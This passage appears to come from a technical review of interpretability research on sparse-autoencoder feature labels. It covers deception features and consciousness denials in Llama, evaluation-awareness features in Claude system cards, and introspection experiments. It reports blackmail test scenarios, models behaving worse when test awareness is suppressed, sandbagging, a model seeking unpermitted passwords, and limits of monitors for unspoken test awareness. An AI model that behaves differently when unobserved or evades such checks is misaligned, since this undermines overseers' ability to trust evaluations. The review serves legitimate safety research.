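The features chosen by label made Llama describe itself as darker but didn't change its choices in the scenarios. Berg and Lulla conclude that such features may change what a model reports about itself without changing what it does. That would be a serious problem for the earlier experiment, whose main outcome is the model's report about itself. But the same features more than doubled Llama's acceptance of harm in the dilemmas, so reports and choices are less separate than Berg and Lulla suggest. The scenarios also measure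 what Llama says it would do, so they, like the self-descriptions, don't measure behaviour in the ordinary sense.

The most relevant test here is subtracting the other three features, which should have made Llama kinder. Two of the three traits did fall slightly, but narcissism rose, and Llama accepted harm about twice as often as without steering. On the dilemmas, both adding and subtracting the features made it more likely to accept harm. The claim that subtracting deception features made a model more honest relies on the same kind of inference, so it also needs a comparison with the unsteered model.

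Berg and Lulla also report that steering their features had no effect on deception. None of these features had a label about lying, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier paper. Part of the result is also uninformative, because in a game where Llama could mislead another player, it made identical choices in every condition, even when a prompt told it to be manipulative. If that prompt didn't change Llama's choices, the game is unlikely to detect the effect of steering a feature. Two scenario questions about deception are better evidence, since the prompt must have raised those scores while steering the features left them at the minimum.

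### Deceiving on request and deceiving unprompted

If a chat model's denial of experience is deceptive, nobody in the conversation told it to deceive. But much of the research on deception in models instructs them to lie, and role-play in ordinary chatbot conversations usually starts with a user's request. A feature for deceiving on request might not apply to a model that deceives unprompted.

Luikham compared instructed deception with deception prompted only by an incentive in Llama 3.1 70B, using directions calculated from the activations instead of SAE features. One set of prompts told the model to be deceptive, while the other described a scenario that gave it an incentive to deceive. While the model was writing its answer, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for making things up and 0.44 for leaving things out. The similarity between random directions would be about 0.01,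 so the overlap is substantial. It is still far from complete, since a cosine of 0.52 means that one direction accounts for only about a quarter of the other's squared length.

Results also depend on which tokens researchers examine. Luikham's classifiers, trained on answers, recognised unprompted deception with a balanced accuracy of 93%. At the last token of the prompt, before the answer began, they scored 53%, close to chance. Yet directions taken from that token worked best for steering deception.

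This also weakens the argument from steering in Llama 3.3. Even if subtracting a feature reliably prevented deception, that wouldn't show that the feature is active when the model deceives. And inactive features alone wouldn't prove that a denial is honest. Luikham tested only one model, on scenarios written by another model, and a language model rated the answers. Few scenarios involved unprompted fabrication, and the two flip rates match 28 and 25 answers out of 29.

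### Are the denials honest?

No independent group appears to have repeated the steering experiment on claims of consciousness. In the closest check, *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) used classifiers instead of steering. They trained the classifiers to detect from a model's activations whether it represents yes or no as the true answer, regardless of which answer it is about to give.

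For this they needed cases where the two differ. They told models to answer yes to everything, or no to everything, so that some answers had to be false. They also included questions that models have been trained to answer misleadingly, such as whether they know how to make explosives. Then they applied the classifiers to more than a hundred questions about consciousness and feelings, in models with 0.6 to 120 billion parameters.

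The models answered that humans are conscious and that they themselves are not. The classifiers gave no clear evidence that these denials were untruthful. Kaiser and Enderby also asked each question in a negated form, such as whether it is true that the model does not have subjective experiences. A model with a general preference for answering yes would agree with both versions.

The two studies don't directly conflict. Kaiser and Enderby asked their questions in an ordinary chat, while Berg and colleagues found claims of consciousness in Llama only after the focus prompt. The two studies' findings on ordinary denials even agree, since subtracting deception features didn't change those either. The classifiers have a weakness similar to that of the SAE labels, because they were trained on questions with known answers and might not work on questions about consciousness. Testing them first on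 answers known to be false gives them a clear advantage over the labels.

There is good evidence that training produces many denials of experience. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) measured denials in 115 models and found that a denial in the first turn of a conversation was the best predictor of another in the third. Models that had chosen to write about consciousness in between were less likely to deny it later. The paper takes this as a sign that denial depends on context rather than on a stable property of the model.

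But a trained answer isn't necessarily dishonest. Developers also train models to answer, correctly, that they can't taste food. A denial would be a performance only if the model represented something different from its answer, and training history alone can't show that.

*Who Put the I in AI?* draws a more even-handed conclusion from the same history. A model's statement is evidence of an inner state only if the statement is about that model and the state helped cause it. In the small models the paper studied, trained denials failed this test just as trained claims did. The same test applies to Llama. Berg and colleagues showed that its answer depends on a prompt and on a few directions in layer 50, but they didn't connect either to an experience or to the absence of one.

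The text and character readings fit the features themselves best. A concept of pretence would explain the talk of illusions, and a change of speaker would explain the move from a meditative voice to a mechanical one. The component reading is also possible, because the features clearly affect the answer after the focus prompt. For the self-representation reading to hold, the features would have to represent that Llama is being dishonest now, and the closest tests of that, in the hidden-loyalty game, gave evidence against it.

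## Features labelled as awareness of being tested

Developers test chat models before release by putting them in invented situations. In one test, Anthropic gives a model company emails showing that an engineer called Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The researchers then watch whether the model tries to blackmail him. If the model treats the situation as probably invented, its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do in a real office.

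A label like "aware of being tested" attributes to the model the belief that the conversation is a test and that the model itself is the one being tested. The model could hold this belief mistakenly while talking to a real customer, or lack it during a test.

Developers can set aside a trial if the model writes that the scenario looks like a test, but not if it suspects a test and doesn't mention it. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) gives this as the reason for looking inside the model. Sonnet 4.5 took no harmful action in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, and it mentioned being tested in more than 80 of them.

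A model can also mention being tested less often than another model without being worse at recognising tests. The UK AI Security Institute compared an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 with Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic published the results in the Opus 4.5 system card. Without written reasoning, Opus mentioned being tested less than half as often as Sonnet (12.7% against 26.5%). But Opus was slightly more accurate than Sonnet when the testers asked it to distinguish tests from real use.

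### Three things that go together

A feature that fires in the blackmail scenario could be responding to at least three things, because the emails are fictional, look contrived and are in fact a test. Other inputs separate them:

| Input | Text about tests or fiction | Text that looks artificial | "I am being tested now" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A teacher asks for help writing a chemistry exam | Fires | Silent | Silent |
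| A designer asks about a web page full of placeholder text | Silent | Fires | Silent |
| The model recognises an everyday question from a published benchmark | Silent | Silent | Fires |
| A tester resends a real customer's message word for word | Silent | Silent | Silent |

The last case is a test, but the text doesn't show that, and the model's activations depend only on the text it receives. A feature for the model's belief that it is being tested should therefore stay inactive. The feature could also represent a character's belief that they are being tested, in which case it would activate when the assistant plays a nervous candidate in a mock job interview.

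### Labels about fakes and fiction

To find relevant features, Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of a version of Sonnet 4.5 saved during post-training. The researchers then ran the same prompts through an early version and the final one, and listed the features whose average activation had risen most. A language model wrote most of the labels, and the researchers rewrote some by hand after looking at the passages that activated the features and the tokens the features promoted.

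The researchers singled out four features, all with handwritten labels. "Fake or suspicious content" fires on false statements and made-up terms, and makes the model more likely to output "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". "Machine-generated text" fires on boilerplate and nonsense, and makes the model more likely to output "lorem", the first word of a standard placeholder text. The other two are "Fictional content and entities" and "Rationalism and AI safety".

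None of these labels refers to the model or a test. The researchers later added six features, with labels such as "Living in a simulation or dream" and "Lessons or tests from fate or God". Of the ten labels, only that last one refers to tests, and the tester is fate or God rather than an AI company. Anthropic says only that the features "might represent or support evaluation awareness". The step from "fake" to "aware of being tested" is the researchers' interpretation and isn't in the labels.

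The comparison between versions used the same prompts, so a rise in activation must come from a change in the model. For the tempting scenarios, the researchers also measured activation only on the prompts, so the features can't have been responding to the model's own remarks about tests. But Sonnet 4.5 had trained on very similar scenarios, and may just have become better at recognizing contrived text of that kind.

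The lists of rising features also included many with no obvious connection to testing. A feature for sexual role-play was among the top ten on three of the four sets of misbehaviour tests, and ranked first on the set about financial crimes. Another top-ten feature fired on colons in data files. People looking for signs of awareness chose the four features from these lists.

### Suppressing the features

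Next, the researchers subtracted each of the ten features from Sonnet 4.5's activations at every token. They did the same with four directions that they had made by contrasting prompts, for example one in which the assistant is "undergoing testing" and one in which it is having a conversation. On the tempting scenarios, all 14 interventions made Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less often. The effects on its actions were smaller:

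| Test | Mentions being tested, unsteered | Harmful actions, unsteered | Harmful actions, with one direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting scenarios (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to about 9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | At most a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

As a control, the researchers subtracted ten random SAE features at the same strength in the tempting scenarios. Mentions of tests fell less, and Sonnet 4.5 took no harmful actions. This is good evidence that the choice of direction matters.

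This doesn't show that the direction stands for a belief about being tested. The scenarios involve falsified records and deleted evidence, and the feature with the most notable effects promotes "fraud" and "suspicious". Subtracting it might make the model less sensitive to wrongdoing, whether or not the model represents the situation as real. Anthropic considers a similar explanation, in which the directions mix awareness of tests with ethical behaviour, and finds it less likely because the features don't appear to encode ethics. That seems too confident for a feature that promotes "fraud".

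One transcript counts against the simplest form of this alternative. With the feature subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 trained a model on user data marked "DO NOT USE" and wrote that it was breaking the policy, so it had noticed the rule.

Steering also can't show whether the features matter when nobody is steering. To test this, the researchers sampled 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, which sometimes misbehaved. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the four features' activations predicted good or bad behaviour only weakly, and even more weakly when measured on the prompts alone. Anthropic concludes that the features explain a small part of the variation in behaviour. If the features do represent the model's belief that it is being tested, either that belief has little influence on whether the model behaves well in a given trial, or the features measure it badly.

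### Later models and stricter controls

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic chose SAE features by a more direct comparison, between synthetic transcripts in which a model knew it was being evaluated and others in which a model was being evaluated but didn't know it. Both sets involve a test, but the transcripts are still text about some model's awareness, so the comparison would just as easily select a feature for stories in which an AI notices a test.

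Subtracting the chosen feature directions modestly increased misbehaviour in simulated conversations run by an auditing model. Steering with random features had similar but weaker effects, and Anthropic attributes part of the result to steering itself. On tests of deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), random features sometimes changed the scores as much as the chosen features did, and steering with some of the chosen features improved the model's behaviour.

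For the Claude Opus 4.6 system card (February 2026), Anthropic stopped using SAE features in these steering tests and used only directions from contrasting prompts. The control directions came from pairs of neutral sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about it leaving. These are better controls than random features because they were made the same way as the directions being tested. Only the direction that contrasted testing with conversation had a clear effect. Subtracting it reduced mentions of tests and made Opus more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from a developer.

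Anthropic offers two explanations. Opus may behave worse when it thinks a situation is real. Or wondering whether it is being tested may help it recognise misuse, in which case it would also wonder this with real users. If the second explanation is right, subtracting the direction removes a useful suspicion, so the steered model's behaviour is a poor guide to the released model's.

The researchers also checked whether steering had removed Opus's suspicion of being tested or only its written mentions of a test. They used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, on the blackmail test. Subtracting the direction almost eliminated the written mentions, but the oracle's answers still indicated signs of awareness in a fairly high share of transcripts. Opus almost never chose blackmail in these runs, but if the oracle is right, that doesn't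 show what Opus would do if it believed Kyle was real.

Adding and subtracting a feature can change behaviour in the same direction, as with some of the "deception" features. In Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, Anthropic studied a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" in a session where the model was searching for passwords it had no permission to use. Subtracting the feature made the model try ordinary means instead. Adding it also reduced the searching, because the model stopped and refused. Anthropic interprets the feature as carrying both the idea of the act and a sense that it is bad. "Fake or suspicious content" could similarly combine an idea with a judgement of it, which would make the effect of subtracting it even harder to interpret.

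### Llama and Gemma

Work outside the large developers has used smaller models and fewer controls. In the sandbagging experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, researchers first tried using features labelled as evaluation awareness, but these did no better than features labelled as expertise, so the result gives little support to their labels. For comparison, the researchers added a sentence to the prompt telling Llama that it was now deployed and not being evaluated. This was effective, but it could have worked by overriding the instruction to do badly.

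In an independent experiment on Gemma 3 27B, published on an online forum, the author looked for features by comparing phrases instead of reading labels. The author used ten pairs of phrases, each pair in a different language, and kept the features that distinguished the two phrases in every pair, which helps exclude features for particular words. The author then wrote four equally long attempts to get a harmful answer from Gemma and ranked them by realism before testing them. The total activation of the features followed the ranking, and steering against the features changed Gemma's behaviour.

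This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from four prompts with no random features for comparison. The author interprets the activations as showing how contrived a scenario is, which belongs in the second column of the earlier table, not the third. The author also points out that if suppressing such features changes more than the model's suspicion of a test, researchers learn what "this entirely different model" would do, not what the original would do in a real situation.

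### Sentences instead of labels

An SAE can only report on concepts that have a place in its dictionary, and a belief like "these emails were written to tempt me" may have none. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the dictionary with ordinary sentences. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation vector $h$ in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short text $z$ about it. The second, the reconstructor $R$, sees only that text and tries to rebuild the vector. Training reduces the average error:

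$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2$$

The reconstructor learns from the true vectors, while the verbalizer learns through reinforcement learning that rewards texts more when they lead to better reconstructions. The trained NLAs explained 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

The loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. Verbalizers that hadn't first learned to describe activations wrote nonsense, so the researchers began by training them on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was told to say what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. The NLA therefore starts out with Claude's guesses about a model's thoughts, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

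The explanations often contain false details. One explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Explanations of a poem about a rabbit quoted lines that weren't in the poem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared at neighbouring tokens. They recommend reading explanations for their themes.

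The researchers could work this out because anyone can check a claim about a passage against the passage. They say evaluation awareness can't be checked against ground truth, because there is nothing comparable to check a claim about the model's beliefs against. The belief might also come from the verbalizer rather than the activation. If a vector encodes only an engineer, an affair and a shutdown, a verbalizer made from Claude could recognise a typical safety test and say so. The researchers concede that a verbalizer could draw inferences beyond what the activation contains.

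The best evidence that explanations can capture something the model uses comes from a toy experiment. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the developer's instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the explanation at one token so that it described a penalty, turned both versions back into vectors, and steered Opus with the difference between them. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector. But the behaviour was fragile and didn't seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public service. The experiment also concerned a reward stated in the prompt, which is easier to represent than a suspicion about who wrote the prompt.

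### Making the inputs more or less like a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't observe whether the model believed it was being tested, so they changed things that should affect that belief and checked whether the explanations changed too. They had a language model grade the explanations for 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one explanation indicated it.

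| Check | What the researchers varied | Transcripts counted as aware |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 16 evaluations, compared with real use | More than 5% on 10 evaluations; 4% of internal coding sessions |
| Steering | A direction for being tested, added or subtracted | Rose when added and fell when subtracted, on all six evaluations |
| Realism | Prompts rewritten to sound like real requests | Equal or lower on all 11 evaluations, with several differences within the noise |

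Opus never mentioned a test in writing on seven of the ten evaluations in the first row. Anthropic found some form of awareness of being tested, mostly unspoken, in 7.6% of Mythos Preview's turns in simulated conversations, and ambiguous signs of it in another 9.4%.

These percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. If each explanation has a small chance $q$ of being graded as aware, independently of the others, the chance of counting a transcript is

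$$1 - (1 - q)^{50}$$

A rate of 4% then needs a $q$ of only about 0.08%, and a rate of 20% needs about 0.45%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and say that the measure can compare conditions but can't measure how strong a belief is. The 4% for coding sessions, which they use as an approximate noise level, comes from 2 transcripts out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be from under 1% to about 14%.

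Both of those transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations. They are the clearest examples of the first reading, because the text was about tests and the measure counted the model as suspecting one. The grading has a similar problem with exam questions. It counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness (GPQA is a set of hard science questions), but not a description of a question's format as that of an Indian chemistry exam. Both explanations identify a type of question, and a student can recognise an exam question in a textbook without believing that an exam is in progress.

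The steering check doesn't distinguish between the readings either. Adding a direction for testing should make explanations mention tests even if the direction represents only the topic of testing. In the realism check, one GPQA problem about identifying a compound became a message from a chemist who had just made the compound in the lab. This rewrite removed the exam style, made the text look less artificial and gave the model less reason to suspect a test, so all three readings predict a drop in the measure.

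The checks rule out the possibility that the explanations mention tests regardless of the input, which was a real possibility for a method that invents details. They also support using the measure to find the more test-like of two prompts, which could help developers who want realistic tests. But they don't show that the measure tracks a belief about the model itself.

The blackmail test was closer to an independent check, because Opus sometimes wrote there that it suspected a test. The NLA measure was lower than the rate of these written mentions. Sampling only 50 tokens from responses of several thousand explains part of the gap, but the NLA explanations did not mention suspicion of a test even at tokens right next to where Opus wrote it.

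The realism check would be more informative if it changed one thing at a time. In one version, a student could send Opus the GPQA problem in its original format and explain that it comes from last year's exam, which gives an ordinary reason for the exam style. In another, the chemist's message could stay the same, but the attached data would include a file name that reveals a benchmark. If the measure stays high for the student and low for the chemist, it tracks the question's format. The opposite result would be the first good evidence that it tracks the model's view of its own situation.

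## Features said to detect changes in the model's own activations

The checks on evaluation awareness were indirect because nobody can set a model's suspicion of a test to a known value. In concept injection, the researchers choose the internal state themselves. They steer the model with a concept's direction, leave the visible text unchanged, and ask the model whether it notices anything. The new part is the question, which has a right answer on every trial, unlike the questions about experience that Berg and colleagues asked Llama.

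The fixed text also helps in judging labels. If a feature behaves differently with and without an injection, the words in the prompt can't be the reason.

### Asking Claude about injected thoughts

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried this on Anthropic's Claude models. To get a vector for a word $c$, he recorded the activation $h_c$ just before the reply to "Tell me about $c$" and subtracted the average for other words:

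$$v_c = h_c - \bar{h}$$

He told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its activations, added a multiple of $v_c$ from the start of the trial, and asked whether the model detected a thought and what it was about. With "constellations" injected, Claude Opus 4.1 said yes and mentioned Orion. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to notice something, and then named the concept.

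Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. With nothing injected, the released models made no false claims in 100 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. In one of the odd failures, with "ocean" injected, the model denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

Lindsey counts a self-description as introspective awareness only if it meets four criteria:

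| Criterion | What it requires | How the experiment addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is correct | Lindsey knows what he injected |
| Grounding | A different state would have led to a different description | He compares trials with and without an injection |
| Internality | The state doesn't influence the description through text the model has already written | The claim to notice something must come before the concept word |
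| Metacognitive representation | The model registers a fact about its state, instead of turning the state straight into words | Only indirectly |

In Lindsey's example for the fourth criterion, someone asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it towards the word "love". The model may begin with the ordinary phrase "I am thinking about" and then produce "love" because of the push, without having first recognised its own state. This explanation is harder to apply when the model is asked whether it detects an injected thought, because a push towards "bread" isn't a push towards "yes". Lindsey argues that the model must therefore have registered something about the injection, but he acknowledges that he hasn't shown such a representation directly.

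The fourth criterion is close to the self-representation reading. If a model detects that its activations have changed, some of its features might carry that information.

### Gates and evidence carriers

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, 2026) looked for those features in Gemma 3 27B, an open chat model from Google. The researchers injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62 and counted a detection whenever the model coherently claimed to notice something, even if it didn't name the concept. Gemma did so on about 38% of injected trials. It made no false claims, but only because the prompts numbered the trials from 1 to 10. When the prompt said "Trial 30", Gemma reliably claimed to detect apples.

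The MLP at layer 45 mattered most. When the researchers replaced its output with the average output from uninjected runs, detection fell from 39.0% to 24.2%. They then examined MLP features with transcoders, the relatives of SAEs that Anthropic used on Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each feature, they calculated how strongly it pushed the first word of the reply towards "Yes" or "No":

$$\text{score}_f = a_f\; d_f \cdot (u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}})$$

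Here $a_f$ is the feature's activation, $d_f$ is its direction, and the $u$ vectors are what the model uses to score the two words. Suppose a feature lowers the score of "Yes" relative to "No" by 0.001 per unit of activation. At an activation of 4,000, it contributes −4. If an injection halves the activation, it contributes −2, and the odds of "Yes" against "No" rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.

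Macar and colleagues called the 200 features with the most negative scores "gates". Many are most active without an injection and become less active as an injection in either direction gets stronger. The researchers then searched the layers between the injection and the gates for features that become more active with a stronger injection and whose directions suppress the gates. They found hundreds of thousands, which they called "evidence carriers". On their account, an injected concept activates the carriers, and the carriers suppress the gates, which otherwise support the default answer "No".

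To test this, they set features to their values from the other kind of run. "Ablating" a gate here means returning it to its level without injection, which is usually higher, so ablation restores the "No".

| | Gates (up to 200) | Evidence carriers (about 441,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, concept injected | 39.5% | 38.6% |
| Detection, concept injected, features returned to uninjected values | 10.1% | 13.8% |
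| Detection, nothing injected, features given their injected values | Up to 25.1% | Up to about 10.5% |

Returning all the carriers to their uninjected values also roughly doubled the top gate's activation. So causal evidence supports the order of events in this account, and changing the gates alone can make Gemma report an injected thought when no concept vector is present.

Some of the effect follows from how the researchers chose the features. They selected gates that push towards "No", so turning 200 of them back up should produce more "No" answers to almost any question of this form. The more informative findings are that injections turn the gates down, and that the 200 features pushing hardest towards "Yes" had no measurable effect on detection. The carrier result is weaker. The 441,000 carriers are about 7% of all the features, since the researchers used dictionaries of about 262,000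 features for each of 24 layers. Carriers respond to the injection by definition, so returning them all to normal undoes much of the injection.

### What the names claim

The automated labels for these features don't mention the model. Claude Opus 4.5 labelled the top gate as firing on tokens that come before an emphatic "no", because its top-activating contexts include a ballplayer saying "Heck no" and several people who can't say no. Another gate fires before "no" in phrases such as "look no further". When "Granite" is injected, one of the top carriers is a feature for geological terms, and others respond to interjections.

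The labels on these features describe text, but interventions show that the features play a role in the model's reports about itself. This is the reverse of the earlier cases, where a label attributed a state to the model and the evidence often pointed to something in the text. A search of the labels for words like "self" or "anomaly" would have missed all of these features.

The label "evidence carrier" implies more than "gate", which describes only what a feature does to an answer. If a geology feature fired during a conversation unrelated to geology, a researcher who could see both would have evidence of tampering. It is harder to tell whether the network treats the activation as evidence or the feature merely happens to reduce the gates' activation.

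The top gate's activation also correlates more strongly with injection strength (−0.85) than with whether Gemma detects the injection (−0.23). For example, the carriers suppressed the gate when "Monuments" was injected, though less than for other concepts, but Gemma never reported that injection.

Chat training seems to produce most of this mechanism. The Gemma base model's answers reported a thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not one had been injected, and its top gate responded much less to injections. In OLMo, an open model with published checkpoints from each stage of training, the ability to distinguish trials with an injected thought from those without first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Pairs from any one subject, including maths, were enough to produce some of this ability, and Macar and colleagues don't know why.

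Gemma still detected some injections, without making false claims, when the researchers swapped the roles or removed them. This is some evidence against the view that detection is part of the assistant character, which the earlier evidence might suggest. Gemma did begin making false claims when the researchers turned the exchange into a story about an AI.

### Which of ten positions changed

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) found a similar division of labour in attention heads rather than features. The researchers showed three smaller chat models a list of ten words and injected a concept at one of the words or at none. The model had to give the word's position or answer "none". The researchers read only the scores for the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't use its own writing as a clue and no other model had to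 grade a reply.

The models named the right position in 44% to 66% of injected trials, averaged over six ways of labelling the positions. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The researchers had screened the vocabulary and kept the 300 words that worked best, so these figures are for a favourable set of concepts. The rate of false reports varied a lot. With shuffled digits as the labels, Llama 3.1 8B named a position on 26 of 30 unaltered prompts.

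The models' answers depended mostly on two groups of attention heads. A set of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers affected whether the model named any position, and one or two later "router heads" affected which position it named. When the researchers gave the gate heads outputs from an injection at one position and the router heads outputs from an injection at another, the models named the position from the router heads in about 38% to 40% of trials and the position from the gate heads in 3% to 5%. When the researchers returned the gate heads to normal, the models mostly answered "none", even though position information was still available from the router heads.

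Zou and colleagues offer that last result as indirect evidence for Lindsey's fourth criterion, since the injected change doesn't pass straight into a position label. The result does show an intermediate stage. However, the researchers trained a selection procedure to find heads that raise or lower the rate of position reports, and a stage that permits or blocks a report needn't represent what the report is about.

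In the Gemma study, no single attention head made much difference. This is probably because of the tasks, since naming a position requires attention heads to carry information from one altered word to the end of the prompt.

### A tendency to say yes

In every detection in the Claude and Gemma experiments, the model answers yes to a question it would normally answer no. An injection might simply make the model less likely to say no. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer is no, and the model didn't say yes more often.

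Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, got equally clean results from plain questions of this kind in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The results were much less clean when they asked questions that more closely resembled the original prompt. At one layer and strength, Qwen agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It agreed in 16% of coherent trials that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it said yes about as often when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about itself.

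They reply that at some layers the original question still gets more yes answers than any of these controls. At the layer with the hands and the cow, Qwen claimed to detect an injection 54% of the time, averaged over injection strengths. If the same tendency affects both questions, it could account for a third to a half of those claims. That leaves a substantial effect, but the raw detection rate clearly overstates it.

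Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. With one description of the intervention and the background document that helped most, injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%. On factual questions with obvious answers, the probability changed by less than 0.2 percentage points. But the main effect multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 82, and, as with Llama's denials of consciousness, an equal push could be invisible on questions whose answers start out nearly certain.

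Their other controls are more useful. Questions of taste, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, started near 50% and moved by at most 8 points. A uniform push of the same size would have moved them to almost 99%, which rules out that explanation. Questions about common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, moved by up to 26 points, and in several conditions they moved more than the question about injection. So an injection seems to disturb answers that the model is unsure of, which may include its answer to the question about its own activations.

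Macar and colleagues also argue against a simple push towards "yes". If detection depended on one direction, reversing a vector that pushes towards "yes" should make it push towards "no". They took pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detects and injected the difference between them in both directions. Both directions led to detection in 23% of pairs. This rules out a single "yes" direction, but the same result would occur if any large disturbance made the model less likely to answer "no".

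### Bypassing the state

Morris and Plunkett raised a different objection in 2025, which they call causal bypassing. An intervention can produce both an internal state and an accurate report of that state by separate routes. Suppose that injecting a vector for "bread" makes a model think about bread, in whatever sense models do, and also directly raises the probability of the word "bread". The report "I'm thinking about bread" would then be accurate and would appear whenever the researcher injected the vector, but the thought would not have helped cause the report.

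According to Macar and colleagues, Morris and Plunkett consider detection the strongest existing test against bypassing, because a vector for bread has no direct link to the idea of an injection. The path through carriers and gates strengthens this argument by showing how a bread vector can affect a yes-or-no answer.

What the path shows depends on which state the model is supposed to be reporting. If the state is the presence of a foreign vector, the path begins with that state and bypasses nothing. If the state is a thought about bread, the path shows little, because the gates respond to many different concepts and the model would answer "yes" for all of them.

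### Improbable text

According to the probability-matching account, injecting "bread" into a model makes it predict text about bread. The prompt is about an experiment, so it is unlikely under those altered predictions, and this leads the model to report that something is wrong. The model would then be responding to the prompt and would not need to examine its own activations.

According to Macar and colleagues, an earlier version of Lederman and Mahowald's paper presented evidence that this mechanism explains some but not all of the behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald have since revised the paper and now call their analysis of the question about another model incomplete, so how much the mechanism explains is uncertain.

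One of their experiments still bears on the probability-matching account. They inserted the injected word, such as "Bread", at the point where the model would normally acknowledge the instructions with "Ok". Under probability matching, this should make the prompt fit the injection slightly better and so make detection less likely. Instead, detection rose at most layers, by up to 11 percentage points in Qwen. The inserted word is also a visible hint, which could have raised detection. But neither model ever claimed a detection when the word was inserted without an injection, so the word alone is not enough to produce a claim.

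### Detecting something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald mainly argue that models detect an injection without access to its content. Qwen answered "apple" in 75% of the 4,733 cases where it claimed a detection but named the wrong concept. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21%. The wrong guesses were common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the researchers had injected. If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should be near misses, such as "toast" for "bread".

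On this view, correct answers come from steering: the injected vector makes the model more likely to talk about bread, and it eventually says the word. Consistent with this, Qwen named the concept much less often when the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the prompt. Inserting the concept word also improved naming more than detection at every layer. Macar and colleagues partly agree, finding that naming and detection depend on largely different layers in Gemma.

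Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that the model had more access to the content of an injected concept. They removed the injection before asking the question and had the model pick from nine concepts. In the best condition, the injected concept and the model's choice shared 1.66 bits of information out of a possible 3.17, roughly as if the model had narrowed nine options down to three. It almost always identified "programming" and never identified "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that steering can make a concept the most likely answer by raising its probability, without the model recognising it as injected, and a multiple-choice question doesn't distinguish this effect from recognition.

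Zou and colleagues found that injecting random directions of the same length as their concept vectors produced no more position reports than injecting nothing. They conclude that the mechanism responds to what is injected, not merely to the fact of an injection. This appears to contradict the claim about content, but both findings can be true, because a mechanism can respond to concept vectors and not to random directions without identifying which concept was injected.

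The comparison with random directions is also uneven, because the researchers screened only the concepts for success and tuned the layer and strength for them. When Lindsey made random vectors longer, the model detected them in 9 of 100 trials. So the mechanism is selective but not restricted to meaningful concepts.

### A trace that a later layer reads

The simplest account does not require the model to monitor its own activations. In this account, an injected "bread" vector leaves a trace in the stored results that attention heads use to process later tokens. When the model is then asked about concepts, the heads retrieve that trace much as they would if the word "bread" had been in the text. The account is first-order because the network represents bread but not the fact that it is representing bread.

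It fits the experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues well, since the model had only the stored results left to consult. They claim only that the model can report an intervention, not that it monitors its own states.

The account explains naming better than detection. If a trace works like a word, the model should confuse traces with words. Lindsey tested this by injecting a concept over the tokens of an unrelated sentence. The Claude models could copy out the sentence and, when asked, name the injected "thought" at rates well above chance. Zou and colleagues put the concept word itself in a list of ten instead of injecting it, and the models rarely picked that position. This control is weaker evidence, because one more unrelated word in such a list hardly stands out.

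So the trace isn't interchangeable with text. A first-order account can accommodate that by adding that an injected vector is unlike anything text produces. The account then relies on a detector for abnormal activations, which makes the gates relevant.

### The model's state or an unusual pattern

An abnormal activation pattern is a state of the network, so any feature that responds to many kinds of disturbance carries information about the model in a weak sense. Zou and colleagues make the stronger claim that detecting an internally caused change counts as introspection, provided the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation. They describe Singh and colleagues as critics who say generic anomaly detection would explain the behaviour and who ask for a separate second-order process.

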